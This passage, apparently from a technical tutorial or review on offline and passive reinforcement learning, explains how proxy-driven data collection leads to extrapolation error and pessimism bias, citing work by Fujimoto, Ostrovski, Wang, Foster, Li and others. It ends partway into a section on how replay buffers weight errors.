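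Extrapolated estimates can be too low or too high, but taking the maximum over actions selects the high ones. If all actions in a state have the same true value and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, the highest of 3 estimates is too high by 0.85$\sigma$ on average. With 18 actions, the full set in Atari games, it is too high by 1.82$\sigma$ on average.

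The error can also grow without limit. Suppose that pressing with force 0.4 gives a reward of 1 and leads back to the same state, that the data contain only this action, and that the model assumes value is proportional to force. Its estimate for full force is then always 2.5 times its estimate $q$ for 0.4. Each round of training replaces $q$ with

$$1 + 0.9 \times 2.5\,q = 1 + 2.25\,q.$$

Starting from 0, $q$ becomes 1, then 3.25, then 8.31, and reaches 2,659 after ten rounds, even though pressing with force 0.4 forever is worth 10.

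### Why a learner that only watches keeps the error

A robot that acted on its own estimates would press with full force the first time it reached the stain and receive a reward of −1. If the model is flexible enough, the next fit lowers the estimate for a force of 1. The highest estimate might now be at 0.9, which the robot tries next, and this repeats until the highest estimate matches the action's true reward. Fujimoto and colleagues note that overestimates can even be useful in this setting, because they lead the agent to places it knows little about.

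A policy driven by the proxy reward keeps pressing with at most 0.4, whatever the learner estimates. Unlike in offline reinforcement learning, the learner continually receives new transitions, but none of them test the wrong estimate.

Random deviations help if they reach the actions with wrong values. If 5 percent of presses have a random force between 0 and 1, then 2 percent of all presses exceed 0.6, and the learner soon discovers the scratches. But with ten joints, the same rate of random actions, and a harmful region that covers 40 percent of each joint's range, only about one action in 190,000 would fall inside that region. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that nobody can exhaustively sample an action space with many continuous dimensions.

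### Three causes and three datasets

Fujimoto and colleagues attribute the error to three related causes. The first is absent data, as with forces above 0.4. The second, model bias, arises in environments with random outcomes, where a finite sample misstates how often each outcome occurs. If an action breaks the brush one time in 20 and appears in the buffer five times, there is a 77 percent chance that the buffer recorded no break. The third, training mismatch, is the skewed weighting described earlier. Reweighting the loss can reduce the mismatch but can't supply missing pairs.

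For a table, they derive the error exactly. Let $P$ be the true transition probabilities, $P_B$ the frequencies in the buffer, $V_B^\pi$ the value of policy $\pi$ computed from the buffer, and $\epsilon(s,a)$ the true value of a pair under $\pi$ minus the computed one. Then

$$\epsilon(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \big(P - P_B\big)(s' \mid s,a)\,\big(r + \gamma V_B^\pi(s')\big) \;+\; \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\,\epsilon(s',a').$$

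The first sum is the error that arises at the pair itself, and the second is the error that bootstrapping carries back from later pairs. A policy that visits only pairs where $P_B = P$ has no error. In a deterministic environment, one visit to a pair is enough to make $P_B = P$ there. Pessimistic methods therefore keep the learner close to the pairs in the data.

To see how large the error was in practice, Fujimoto and colleagues trained agents on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They used DDPG, an algorithm in which one network estimates values and a second learns to output the action with the highest estimate. The learner acted in the environment only for evaluation.

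| Dataset | How the data arose | What happened to the learner |
|---|---|---|
| Final buffer | Everything that another DDPG agent experienced in 1 million steps of training, with strong random noise added to its actions | Highly unstable value estimates and poor performance |
| Concurrent | The buffer of another DDPG agent, with weaker noise, from which both agents trained at the same time | A large performance gap in every trial, and divergent value estimates |
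| Imitation | 1 million transitions from a fully trained agent | A quick move to actions the expert never took, rapidly diverging estimates, and failure to learn |

The imitation result is the most relevant to a strong proxy policy. The expert's behavior had the highest returns available to the agents, but its data contained the least information about what happens when an agent acts differently. A policy that has converged on a proxy produces equally narrow data, without the expert's high returns.

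The concurrent dataset is the closest to decoupled learning, since a second agent learns from the first one's buffer as it grows. Both agents pursued the same reward and differed only in their initial networks and what followed from that, so the data were about as relevant to the learner as another agent's data can be. The learner still fell far behind. Data gathered under a proxy would normally match the learner's policy less well. These experiments used an algorithm with no safeguard against extrapolation, so they show how severe the problem is without one, not the best result available.

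### Two agents, one stream of data

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) turned the concurrent setup into a systematic method in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They took the idea from a 1963 experiment by the psychologists Richard Held and Alan Hein, who coupled two young animals so that both saw the same things but only one controlled the movement. Only that animal developed normal visual abilities.

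In tandem learning, an active agent plays and fills a replay buffer. A passive agent with the same architecture but different initial weights trains on the same batches as the active agent, in the same order. Both use Double-DQN, a form of deep Q-learning in which one network picks the next action for the training target and a delayed copy of that network supplies the action's value. A full run lasts 200 million steps by the active agent, and the buffer holds the latest million transitions.

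Across 57 Atari games, the passive agent generally failed to learn adequately from data that were enough for its twin. Ostrovski and colleagues found the same effect on small control tasks, on simplified Atari games and with a different, distributed agent. The two networks' values tended to be similar for the actions that the active agent preferred, but less closely related for other actions. After 100 million steps, the networks' preferred actions differed in more than 75 percent of the states in the buffer, on average. In about 12 of the 57 games, the passive network strongly overestimated some values, and the overestimates grew as training went on.

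Disagreement does no harm in states where the choice of action has no lasting effect. Ostrovski and colleagues think this explains why Pong, which has only three actions, was one of the few games where the passive agent did well.

They then varied the data. The passive agent recovered a larger share of the active agent's performance when the active agent acted randomly more often, and a smaller share when it acted more greedily. Randomness in the environment, which sometimes repeated the previous action instead of executing the new one, made no substantial difference, since it didn't add new actions to the data. A larger buffer for the passive agent mostly delayed its decline. More training on the same data made the passive agent worse, so too little training alone doesn't explain its poor performance.

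### Starting from a good policy

In a harder test, the forked version, Ostrovski and colleagues removed the difference in initial weights. They trained one agent normally for part of the run, then copied its network. They froze the original and let it keep playing, while the copy continued to train on the data the original produced. Although the copy started out identical to the policy generating the data, its performance fell rapidly in all but the easiest games.

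The copy began with good values, but training on a narrow dataset constrains only the outputs that the dataset covers, while every update changes parameters that all outputs share. Suppose the best action in a state is worth 10 and another, rarely seen in the data, is worth 9.8. If the estimate for the second action drifts up by 0.3, the learner switches to it. The switch loses only 0.2 if the estimates elsewhere remain good, but it may lead to states that are even rarer in the data, where the estimates are worse.

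The decline was slower when Ostrovski and colleagues froze the replay buffer instead of the policy. The frozen buffer held only a million transitions, but they came from many successive versions of the agent, whereas a frozen policy produces an unlimited number of similar transitions. In a third variant, the active agent repeatedly trained for a million steps and then returned to its weights at the fork. The copy did better on these data than on data from a frozen policy, but not clearly better than on the frozen buffer. A proxy policy that has stopped improving is like the frozen policy, so running it for a long time may add many transitions to the buffer but little variety.

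### Why bootstrapping amplifies the error

The growing overestimates suggest that bootstrapping is to blame, as in the doorway example. To test this, Ostrovski and colleagues replaced parts of the passive agent's target,

$$r + \gamma\, \bar Q_i\big(s', \arg\max_{a'} Q_j(s',a')\big),$$

where $\bar Q$ is the delayed copy of $Q$. Normally, $i$ and $j$ both stand for the passive agent. The experimenters let the active agent supply the value, the choice of action, or both. With both, the two networks trained on identical sequences of targets.

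Using the active agent's values almost entirely removed the overestimation but narrowed the performance gap only a little. The passive agent still failed to learn effectively in all but the easiest games. Bootstrapping therefore explains much of the overestimation, but even moderate wrong values are enough to produce a bad policy.

A second experiment removed bootstrapping. After a fork, the copy learned by regression to predict the return, meaning the total reward that had followed each action in the data, so its targets involved no maximum and none of its own estimates. It predicted the returns in the data well, but when it chose the actions with the highest predictions, its performance collapsed as badly as before. A copy with fresh initial weights also learned to predict the returns, but never played better than a random policy.

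For these reasons, Ostrovski and colleagues call bootstrapping an amplifier rather than the cause. They propose that the cause is a function approximator that assigns wrong values to actions that are rare in the data. The learner still acts by choosing the action with the highest estimated value, so it picks actions whose estimates are wrongly high. In the stain example, regression on observed returns would remove the target of 0.9 at the doorway, but a robot that reached the stain would still press with full force.

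This also distinguishes the effect from the divergence that can arise when function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy data are combined. A learner that avoids that divergence can still learn wrong values from narrow data. Logging the prediction error on the buffer would not reveal the problem, because that error was low in the regression experiment.

### How much acting of its own the learner needs

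Ostrovski and colleagues also let the passive agent play and mixed its own transitions into its training batches. The gap shrank substantially when these transitions made up 10 to 20 percent of the batch and disappeared at 50 percent.

In decoupled learning, transitions from the proxy policy already need true-reward labels, so letting the learner control half of the steps doesn't increase the number of labels. It does halve the number of steps that the proxy guides. The mixing percentages come from agents that shared a reward, and the best mixture may differ when the behavior policy pursues a proxy, because the data it collects then contain less of what the learner needs.

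*Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern in a different type of agent, DreamerV3, which learns a model of its environment and trains its policy on episodes that the model generates. Although the way an environment responds to actions doesn't depend on any particular task, the model still makes mistakes, and the policy learns to exploit them, just as taking a maximum over estimated values favors those that are too high.

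Chen and colleagues compared active and tandem agents on 31 tasks, mostly in simulated robotics, and added an agent that had the active agent's complete buffer from the start. The two agents that did not interact with the environment generally did worse than the active one. In a maze task, only the active agent reached the goal. The median number of visits in the buffer to places along its final path was 650, compared with 54.5 and 37 for the other two agents' paths. All three agents had the same data overall, but those data were concentrated where the active agent's policy went.

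Chen and colleagues let an offline agent interact with its environment in response to its model's prediction errors. It matched the active agent with new interaction equal to 6 percent of the offline dataset. Exploration data also reduced the loss, but expert demonstrations alone were not enough. The researchers recommend collecting data under a mix of task and exploration rewards. A designer who uses a proxy could do the same by adding an exploration bonus to it. Most of the researchers' results average only three runs per task, so the 6 percent figure is better read as evidence that a small amount of new interaction can be enough than as a target.

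### Larger networks and other losses

A more expressive network could represent the drop in value above 0.6, but it could not learn about the drop from data that end at 0.4. On small control tasks, Ostrovski and colleagues found that wider networks reduced the gap between active and passive agents, while deeper ones increased it. When the passive agent used the active agent's lower layers and trained only the final, linear layer, it did as well as the active agent. This left it far less freedom to group states and actions wrongly, but only because the active agent had already learned the other layers.

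*For SALE* (Fujimoto, Chang and colleagues, 2023) reports the problem even in an agent that collected its own data. The researchers gave the value network additional inputs computed from the state and action together. This improved performance on average, but on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, the estimated values sometimes jumped as performance dropped. The severity depended on the number of these inputs and the size of the replay buffer. They suspect that a larger input that depends on the action gives the network more ways to extrapolate wrongly to actions it hasn't seen.

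Their remedy clips the next state's value in the target to the range of values that the network estimates for pairs in the data. If the presses up to 0.4 were the only data, the doorway target would fall from 0.9 to 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, and the robot would correctly empty the bin. But a single pair valued at 5 elsewhere in the buffer would raise the limit and return the target to 0.9. Clipping also does not change the robot's choice at the stain. The method is designed to keep values stable until interaction corrects them, which never happens if the proxy alone drives the policy.

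Changing the loss or the optimizer has not solved the problem in general. Ostrovski and colleagues found that the Adam optimizer improved both the active and passive agents but left the gap between them about the same. QR-DQN, which learns the whole distribution of returns instead of the average, was a much better passive learner in some games and a worse one in others. The gap shrank most when the passive network learned to copy the active network's values for all actions in each state, including those the active agent didn't take. This shows how much the missing values matter, but in decoupled learning no existing network can supply the true values of the untried actions.

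### Good coverage can still be insufficient

The data in the examples so far have an obvious gap, but two theoretical results show that learning can require an impractical amount of data even when the data have reasonable coverage and the model can represent the true values exactly.

Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020), in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?*, consider values that are a weighted sum of $d$ known features. They make two assumptions. First, the model can represent the value function of every policy, a condition called realizability. Second, the data cover all directions of the feature space equally well, in the sense that the smallest eigenvalue of the feature covariance matrix is $1/d$, the highest possible when features have length at most 1. For a task with one step, these assumptions are sufficient, and ordinary regression needs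 only a moderate amount of data. For $H$ steps, any algorithm needs on the order of

$$\left(\frac{d}{2}\right)^{H}$$

samples to estimate the value of a policy to within a constant error with probability 0.9.

The proof uses a chain of levels. Each level has $d/2$ ordinary states, which appear in the data, and one special state, which does not. The special state's feature vector is the sum of the $d/2$ ordinary ones divided by $\sqrt{d/2}$. Since values are linear in the features, its value must be $\sqrt{d/2}$ times that of an ordinary state. One action in each ordinary state leads to the next level's special state, so estimating that action's value requires multiplying by this factor, and the multiplication is repeated at each level.

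With $d = 8$, the factor is 2. Suppose the learner estimates the average reward at the last level to within 0.01, which takes about 10,000 samples per state. After ten levels the error is 0.01 × 1,024 = 10.24, which exceeds the highest possible return because rewards are at most 1 per step. To tell a value of 1 from a value of 0 at the top, the learner must detect an average reward of 1/1,024 at the last level in otherwise random rewards, which takes about a million samples. With twenty levels, that rises to about a trillion samples.

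The same bound applies to choosing a policy. Wang and colleagues add a first decision between a fixed reward of 0.5 and the chain, much like the choice between left and right in the two-turn example. Their main theorem allows data from any distribution, including one that no policy would produce. For data from a single fixed policy, they prove another exponential bound under a weaker realizability assumption.

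The missing special states make the concentrability coefficient infinite, but learning can take an impractical number of samples even when the coefficient is small for all policies. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, using tasks where the coefficient is at most 16, there are two actions, and the learner knows that the correct value function is one of only two candidates. Any algorithm still needs a number of samples that grows at least with the cube root of the number of states, and tasks with camera images have a practically unlimited number of states.

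In this construction, the learner's only real decision is between a safe option worth 3/8 and a risky one worth either 1/4 or 1/2, omitting a common factor. The risky option leads to one of many intermediate states, but only some of these are reachable, and the data don't show which.

| | First world | Second world |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that are reachable | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance that a reachable state leads to the reward | 1/4 | 1/2 |
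| Chance that an unreachable state leads to a decoy | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Share of sampled transitions that lead to the reward | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Share of sampled transitions that lead to the decoy | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| Better option | safe | risky |

In both worlds, the other half of the transitions lead to a state without reward. If each intermediate state appears only once in the data, the data can't distinguish the worlds. Repeated visits to the same state would help, since two visits both lead to the reward with probability 1/32 in the first world and 1/16 in the second, but repeats are rare with enough states.

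Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, illustrates the unreachable states with a cleaning robot whose dataset includes times when someone had put it on a shelf. A proxy-driven policy that acts in the real environment can't produce such data by itself. For data that policies do produce, Foster and colleagues prove a second bound, which replaces unreachable states with states that are unlikely at the relevant time. With $C$ for the largest concentrability coefficient they allow, the number of samples is at least a constant times the smallest of

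$$\frac{S^{1/3}}{(\log S)^2}, \qquad 2^{C/32}, \qquad 2^{1/(1-\gamma)}.$$

This bound rules out a general guarantee that a moderate amount of data is enough for any number of states, coefficient and horizon. For a coefficient of 400, though, the second term is about 5,800, so learning from data of realistic size may still be possible.

Bellman completeness is one of two additional conditions that can restore such guarantees, and the guarantee for Hy-Q also requires it. A larger network is not automatically safer in theory either. Che points out that enlarging a model never harms realizability but can destroy completeness, because the model may be unable to represent the updates of the new functions.

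The other condition is how designers store the data. Foster and colleagues assume that the learner receives separate transitions, while Tkachuk, Weisz and Szepesvári (2024) assume complete episodes in *Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL*. With complete episodes, the learner can skip states where the choice of action hardly matters and use the sum of the rewards along the skipped part, which avoids targets that the model can't represent.

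| What the model can represent | What the data cover | Form of the data | Is a polynomial amount of data enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values of all policies | All feature directions | Separate transitions | No (Wang and colleagues) |
| Values of all policies | Everything any policy reaches | Separate transitions | No (Foster and colleagues) |
| Values of all policies, linear in known features | Everything any policy reaches | Complete episodes | Yes (Tkachuk and colleagues) |
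| All exact updates (Bellman completeness) | Everything any policy reaches | Separate transitions | Yes (earlier work that Che reviews) |

The third row gives designers a reason to keep episodes intact, which takes little effort. But the guarantee is far from practical. The number of episodes it requires grows with $C^4H^7d^4/\varepsilon^2$, and in the two-turn example, the coefficient of 400 alone contributes a factor of 25.6 billion. Tkachuk and colleagues also assume that one fixed policy collected all the data, but a proxy policy usually changes as it trains. They leave open whether any algorithm can do the computation efficiently.

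## Pessimistic learning and its pull toward the proxy's behavior

A pessimistic learner avoids actions that appear rarely or never in the data, so overestimating their value no longer leads it to choose them. When the data were gathered under a proxy reward, the rare actions are mostly those that score poorly under the proxy, and the learner avoids them even if they score well under the true reward.

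### Three ways to avoid untried actions

Some methods constrain the policy to the data. Fujimoto and colleagues proposed BCQ (batch-constrained Q-learning) in the same paper that named extrapolation error. A generative network learns which actions the buffer contains in each state and proposes several similar ones, a second network adjusts them slightly, and the learner takes the one with the highest estimated value. The training target uses the same restricted choice:

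$$r + \gamma \max_{a' \in \mathcal{A}_D(s')} Q(s',a'),$$

where $\mathcal{A}_D(s')$ is the set of proposals. In the stain example, all proposals would lie near or below a force of 0.4, so the false estimate of 1 for full force would never enter a target.

TD3+BC, which Fujimoto and Gu introduced in 2021, constrains the policy with a penalty instead. TD3 is a standard algorithm for continuous actions, and BC stands for behavior cloning, which means imitating the actions in the data. The policy maximizes

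$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[\lambda\, Q(s,\pi(s)) - (\pi(s)-a)^2\big],$$

where $D$ is the buffer and $\lambda$ weighs value against imitation. Suppose the presses in the buffer average 0.3 and the learner estimates the value of each press as equal to its force. The objective then has its maximum at a force of $0.3 + \lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.2$ the robot presses with 0.4, with $\lambda = 0.6$ it finds the best force of 0.6, and with $\lambda = 0.8$ it scratches the floor. Nothing in the buffer shows which weight is right.

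CQL (conservative Q-learning), by Kumar and colleagues in 2020, lowers the values of untried actions. In the form that Che gives, each round of training minimizes

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\mu}\big[Q(s,a)\big] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[(Q(s,a)-y(s,a))^2\big].$$

Here $y$ is the usual bootstrapped target, and $\mu$ is a distribution over actions that doesn't have to match the data. The term with $\alpha$ pushes down the value of every action that $\mu$ can pick, while the squared error holds up only the values of actions in the buffer. In a table, setting the derivative to zero gives

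$$Q(s,a) = y(s,a) - \alpha\,\frac{\mu(a\mid s)}{\beta(a\mid s)},$$

where $\beta$ is the behavior policy. An action that the behavior policy takes one time in twenty therefore loses 19 times as much value as its alternative if $\mu$ is uniform over the two.

IQL (implicit Q-learning), by Kostrikov, Nair and Levine in 2021, never queries the value of an action outside the data. It estimates a value $V(s)$ for each state by minimizing

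$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\Big[\,\big|\tau - \mathbb{1}\{Q(s,a)<V(s)\}\big|\,\big(Q(s,a)-V(s)\big)^2\Big],$$

and then uses $r + \gamma V(s')$ as the target for $Q$. With $\tau = 0.5$, $V$ is the average value of the actions in the data, and as $\tau$ approaches 1 it approaches the highest value among them. The final policy imitates the data but gives exponentially more weight to actions whose $Q$ exceeds $V$.

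Theoretical work often uses a simpler rule, which subtracts a penalty of about $1/\sqrt{n}$ from the estimate for a pair that occurs $n$ times. TD3 is already mildly pessimistic because it trains two value networks and uses the lower estimate. Che points out that this equals the average of the two estimates minus half their difference. Using the lower estimate offers little protection when both networks extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

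### What pessimism guarantees

The main guarantee is easiest to see for a single decision. Let $R(a)$ be the true value of an action and $L(a)$ a lower bound on it that the learner computes from the data. The learner picks the action $\hat a$ with the highest lower bound. For any other action $a^\dagger$,

$$R(a^\dagger) - R(\hat a) \;\le\; R(a^\dagger) - L(\hat a) \;\le\; R(a^\dagger) - L(a^\dagger).$$

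The left inequality holds because $L(\hat a)$ is at most $R(\hat a)$, and the right one because no action has a higher lower bound than $\hat a$. The loss is therefore at most the amount by which the learner underestimates $a^\dagger$. Uncertainty about the other actions does not affect this bound, whereas a single overestimated action can mislead a learner that picks the action with the highest estimate.

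Jiang and Xie extend this to policies in tasks with many steps. The data are $n$ independent transitions, $\mathcal F$ is the finite set of value functions that the learner considers, $\Pi$ is its set of policies, and $J$ denotes expected return. Choose any policy $\pi$ in $\Pi$ whose concentrability coefficient $C_\pi$ is finite. Suppose $\mathcal F$ contains the true values of every policy in $\Pi$ and, for the chosen $\pi$, also the result of every exact Bellman update. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$, the learned policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies

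$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; c\,\frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C_\pi\,\log(|\mathcal F||\Pi|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $c$ is a constant and $V_{\max}$ the largest possible return. This version of $C_\pi$ compares the discounted share of time that $\pi$ spends on each pair with the pair's share of the data, instead of comparing them turn by turn.

The proof has four steps:

1. For each policy, the learner discards every value function whose estimated Bellman error on the data exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon_0$, which is proportional to $V_{\max}^2\log(|\mathcal F||\Pi|/\delta)/n$. The true value function has no Bellman error, so it survives with high probability.
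2. The learner takes the lowest return that any surviving function predicts for the policy. This is a valid lower bound, because the true function is among the survivors. The learner then selects the policy with the highest lower bound.
3. By the two inequalities above, its loss relative to $\pi$ is at most the amount by which the lower bound underestimates $\pi$.
4. That amount is at most the average size of the Bellman error along the path of $\pi$, divided by $1-\gamma$. On the data, the mean squared Bellman error of a survivor is at most $2\varepsilon_0$, so along the path of $\pi$ it is at most $2C_\pi\varepsilon_0$. Taking the square root gives the bound.

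The guarantee holds for every covered $\pi$ at once, so even if the data don't cover the best policy, the learner is guaranteed to do nearly as well as the best policy they do cover. But this learner would have to search through all policies. Jiang and Xie note that the practical versions with neural networks change steps the proof depends on.

### Coverage by a proxy means closeness to the proxy

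If a policy visits its rarest pair once per episode, that pair appears about $N/C_\pi$ times in $N$ episodes of data. A penalty of $1/\sqrt n$ is then about $\sqrt{C_\pi/N}$, the same form as the guarantee. With a 5 percent deviation rate, a pair's penalty grows by a factor of about 4.5 for each choice against the proxy needed to reach it.

Suppose the learner in the running example has 1,000 episodes and knows that going right leads to turn 2 without a reward, so only the final rewards are uncertain. The buffer contains about 950 lefts, so the lower bound for left is $0.5 - 1/\sqrt{950} = 0.47$. The learner's choice then depends on the number of downs.

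| Downs in the buffer | Lower bound for down | Choice at turn 1 | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | left | 8% |
| 1 | 0 | left | 21% |
| 2 | 0.29 | left | 26% |
| 3 | 0.42 | left | 21% |
| 4 or more | 0.50 or higher | right | 24% |

The pessimistic learner changes its choice only if the data contain at least four downs, even though each down has the correct label of 1. A tabular learner without a penalty needs only one, so it would find the best policy in 92 percent of runs. The pessimistic learner finds it in 24 percent and otherwise does what the proxy favors at turn 1. If it also penalizes its estimate for right, which has about 50 visits, it needs at least seven downs, which only 1.4 percent of runs contain.

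This bias fades with more data. It takes about 3,100 episodes to have a 95 percent chance of at least four downs, compared with 1,197 for at least one. The number of episodes needed grows quickly as the better action's advantage shrinks. If down were worth 0.6 instead of 1, the learner would need about 90 downs, or 36,000 episodes, before it preferred down to left.

The penalties in the practical algorithms often depend on an action's share of the data rather than its count, so collecting more data under the same proxy often doesn't help. The next table shows the outcome in the running example with unlimited episodes. The BCQ result is for a discrete-action version that excludes any action less than 0.3 times as likely as the most common one.

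| Method | Setting | Result with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty of $1/\sqrt n$ | any | right, then down |
| BCQ | threshold of 0.3 | left, since both right and down stay excluded |
| CQL | uniform $\mu$, $\alpha$ above 0.026 | left |
| IQL | $\tau$ below 0.95 | left |

CQL subtracts $10\alpha$ from both down and right, so right ends up at $1 - 20\alpha$, while left loses only $0.53\alpha$. IQL gives turn 2 a value of 0.11 with $\tau = 0.7$ and 0.32 with $\tau = 0.9$, because 95 percent of the actions there are up. A smaller $\alpha$ or a larger $\tau$ can avoid these outcomes, but it also weakens the protection against errors in the estimates of rare actions.

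Another common penalty is the logarithm of the ratio between the learner's and the behavior policy's action probabilities. For a learner that always goes down, this is $\ln 20$, or about 3, no matter how many downs the buffer contains. Jiang and Xie criticize the penalty for a different reason, which is that the logarithm grows so slowly that it permits enormous ratios. Five choices against the proxy raise the ratio to 3.2 million but add only about 15 to the penalty. The penalty can therefore discourage a departure from the proxy that has many examples in the buffer, yet fail to prevent one that has none.

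Pessimism also favors the proxy because a pessimistic learner usually maximizes its worst possible return rather than minimizing its largest possible loss relative to the best policy. In the earlier example of two worlds, where the buffer contains no downs, going right and then down a quarter of the time kept the larger of the two possible losses to 0.375. The worst possible return is $0.5 - 1.5p$ when the learner plays "right, down" with probability $p$, so a learner that maximizes it always goes left and loses 0.5 in the good world. Jiang and Xie point out that the two objectives are equivalent in most of reinforcement learning but not when the learner guards against the worst case, so designers have to choose between them.

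### How tight the guarantees are

A better algorithm could remove some of this bias, but not the need for data on the policy that the learner is supposed to match. Zurek, Zamir and Chen (2025), in *Optimal Single-Policy Sample Complexity and Transient Coverage for Average-Reward Offline RL*, study tasks that never end, where the aim is the highest average reward per step. Earlier guarantees for this setting depended on properties of all policies, including ones the learner would never use. Their bound depends only on the target policy. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the loss is at most on the order of

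$$\sqrt{\frac{S\,\lVert h\rVert}{m}},$$

where $S$ is the number of states and $\lVert h\rVert$ measures how much the starting state affects the total reward collected under the target policy. The effective size of the dataset, $m$, is set by the pairs that the target policy uses: each needs $m$ times the policy's long-run share of time in that state, plus a fixed extra amount. Zurek and colleagues also prove a lower bound showing that no algorithm can make the loss shrink faster as $m$ grows.

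The fixed extra amount matters when a proxy gathers the data. Suppose the best policy for the office robot is to leave the drafty doorway, go down a corridor once, and then clean a back room forever. The corridor takes up none of its time in the long run. But Zurek and colleagues construct an example in which even unlimited data on the states a policy visits in the long run isn't enough if the data lack the states it passes through on the way. A limited number of samples from those states is enough, and the number needed grows at most roughly with the square of the time the policy takes to reach a central state. So designers who place the robot in the back room to collect data still need some data from the corridor, which the robot won't collect if its proxy rewards staying at the door.

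These results are for tabular problems with known rewards. With function approximation, covering one good policy is enough only under further conditions. According to Che, it is enough when transitions and rewards are linear in known features, but not when the model can represent only the values of a single policy. Che suspects that it is also enough when the data consists of complete episodes and the model can represent the values of all policies, but no one has proved this. In some cases the coefficient overstates the difficulty. For linear models under Bellman completeness, Jiang and Xie show that the data may need to cover only the average feature vector of the target policy. Data on actions that the proxy favors can then reduce uncertainty about other actions that share their features.

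### Good policies from wrong rewards

The data can affect an agent's learned behavior more than the reward labels do. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained offline algorithms on standard datasets after replacing the true reward with zero everywhere, random numbers between 0 and 1, or its negative. They tested five algorithms, including CQL and IQL, on 15 datasets of simulated walking and running and 15 of robot-arm tasks, training about 16,000 agents.

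The results below are for ATAC, an algorithm with a theoretical guarantee of pessimism, on Hopper, the one-legged robot. An expert scores 100. For the wrong rewards, Li and colleagues also removed the transitions in which the robot falls, so the fairest comparison is with the true reward when those transitions are also removed.

| Source of the data | Score of the data | True reward | True reward, falls removed | Zero reward | Random reward | Negative reward |
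|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 1.2 | 5.6 | 18.8 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| Moderately good policy | 44.3 | 84.8 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Mixture of policies from training | 15.0 | 101.5 | 99.4 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |

On data from the moderately good policy, an agent rewarded for the opposite of the task scored 91.5, about twice the data's score and well above the 53.3 from plain imitation. The reward labels can't explain this. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner approximately maximizes the labeled reward under the constraint that it never leaves the states and actions in the data, which they call a "survival instinct". Hopper episodes end when the robot falls, so the long episodes in the data are the ones in which it keeps moving. A policy that has to stay within the data for a long time must therefore hop without falling, whatever the labels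 are.

A small grid world shows the mechanism with the running example's penalty, which is proportional to $1/\sqrt n$. The true reward is 1 for reaching a key and −1 for touching lava, and the episodes that touched lava ended early. A tabular learner with this penalty reached the key under all three wrong rewards, although imitating the same data failed. The learner succeeded because it gave the lowest value to anything beyond the end of a short episode, and the longest episodes were those that had reached the key.

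The effect is weaker when the data leave the learner more choice. On the mixture of policies, which contains many ways to stay upright, the wrong rewards lowered the score by 22 to 51 points, but it stayed well above the data's score of 15. In HalfCheetah, a running task in which every episode lasts 1,000 steps, learning from wrong rewards in most cases at best roughly matched the data's performance. On HalfCheetah data from a moderately good policy, CQL scored 57 with the true reward and about 43 with each of the wrong ones. The effect also depends on the algorithm. On data from a moderately good policy for Walker2d, a two-legged robot, ATAC generally did well under wrong rewards, while CQL scored at most 15, compared with 81 under the true reward. Li and colleagues also tuned the strength of pessimism separately for each dataset and reward, based on true performance in trial runs, which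 designers without access to the true reward could not do.

The experiments are evidence that a pessimistic learner absorbs preferences that are in the data but not in the reward labels. In these datasets, the preferences happened to agree with the true reward or were neutral. Li and colleagues caution that they may also oppose what the designers want, in which case even correct labels would not produce the right behavior. They also caution that relabeling the data with another reward can't easily remove these preferences. Decoupled learning relies on this kind of relabeling. But none of the datasets came from a proxy that conflicts with the true reward, so the experiments don't show how much harm data from such a proxy would do.

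Li and colleagues recommend training an offline algorithm on wrong rewards as well as the true one, to separate the effect of the reward from the effect of the data. A designer could run the same test on data gathered under a proxy reward. If the learner behaves much the same under the true reward and its negative, the data is determining the policy.

### When the bias is the smaller harm

A bias toward the proxy's behavior often reduces reward by less than the error it prevents would. In the stain example, the robot earns 0.2 less than the best press would earn if it stays within the data, and 1.6 less if it relies on its extrapolated values.

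The same comparison shows how promising an untried action must be to justify the risk. Suppose the buffer contains no examples of down, and down is worth 1 with probability $q$ and −1 otherwise. Going right and then down has an expected return of $2q - 1$, which exceeds the 0.5 for left only if $q$ is above 0.75. For a robot with ten joints, few untried actions are that promising, because most combinations of movements do nothing useful.

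Pessimism is therefore a sensible default when mistakes have serious consequences, the learner can't test its policy before deployment, and the proxy's own policy performs acceptably under the true reward. Jiang and Xie describe a variant suited to this case that maximizes the worst-case improvement over a reference policy, which can be the policy that gathered the data. The learned policy never does worse than the reference as long as the true environment is among the models that the learner counts as consistent with the data.

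The bias can be useful if the data leave out only what is dangerous. Li and colleagues removed every transition with a safety cost from 16 datasets and trained two ordinary pessimistic algorithms on the rest. The results were comparable to those of the best specialized safety methods on three of the four types of task. Li and colleagues call these results preliminary, and they are averages of only three runs.

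Pessimism is less useful when the proxy's policy is poor. A robot that stays at the drafty door may collect a steady proxy reward and accomplish almost nothing, so a guarantee of doing no worse is of little use. Pessimism is also less useful when the learner can gather its own data, because a learner that underrates the action "down" never takes it and so never corrects its estimate. With decoupled learning, designers can make the deployed policy pessimistic and still let the policy that gathers data try the actions with the least data in the buffer.

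## Replay data concentrated in states the proxy favors

A learner can choose the wrong action even when the replay buffer contains every relevant action with correct labels. A model that shares parameters across states usually can't fit all of them exactly, and training reduces error most in the states that appear most often in the buffer. When the agent collects data while pursuing a proxy reward, those are the states the proxy favors.

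### How the buffer weights errors

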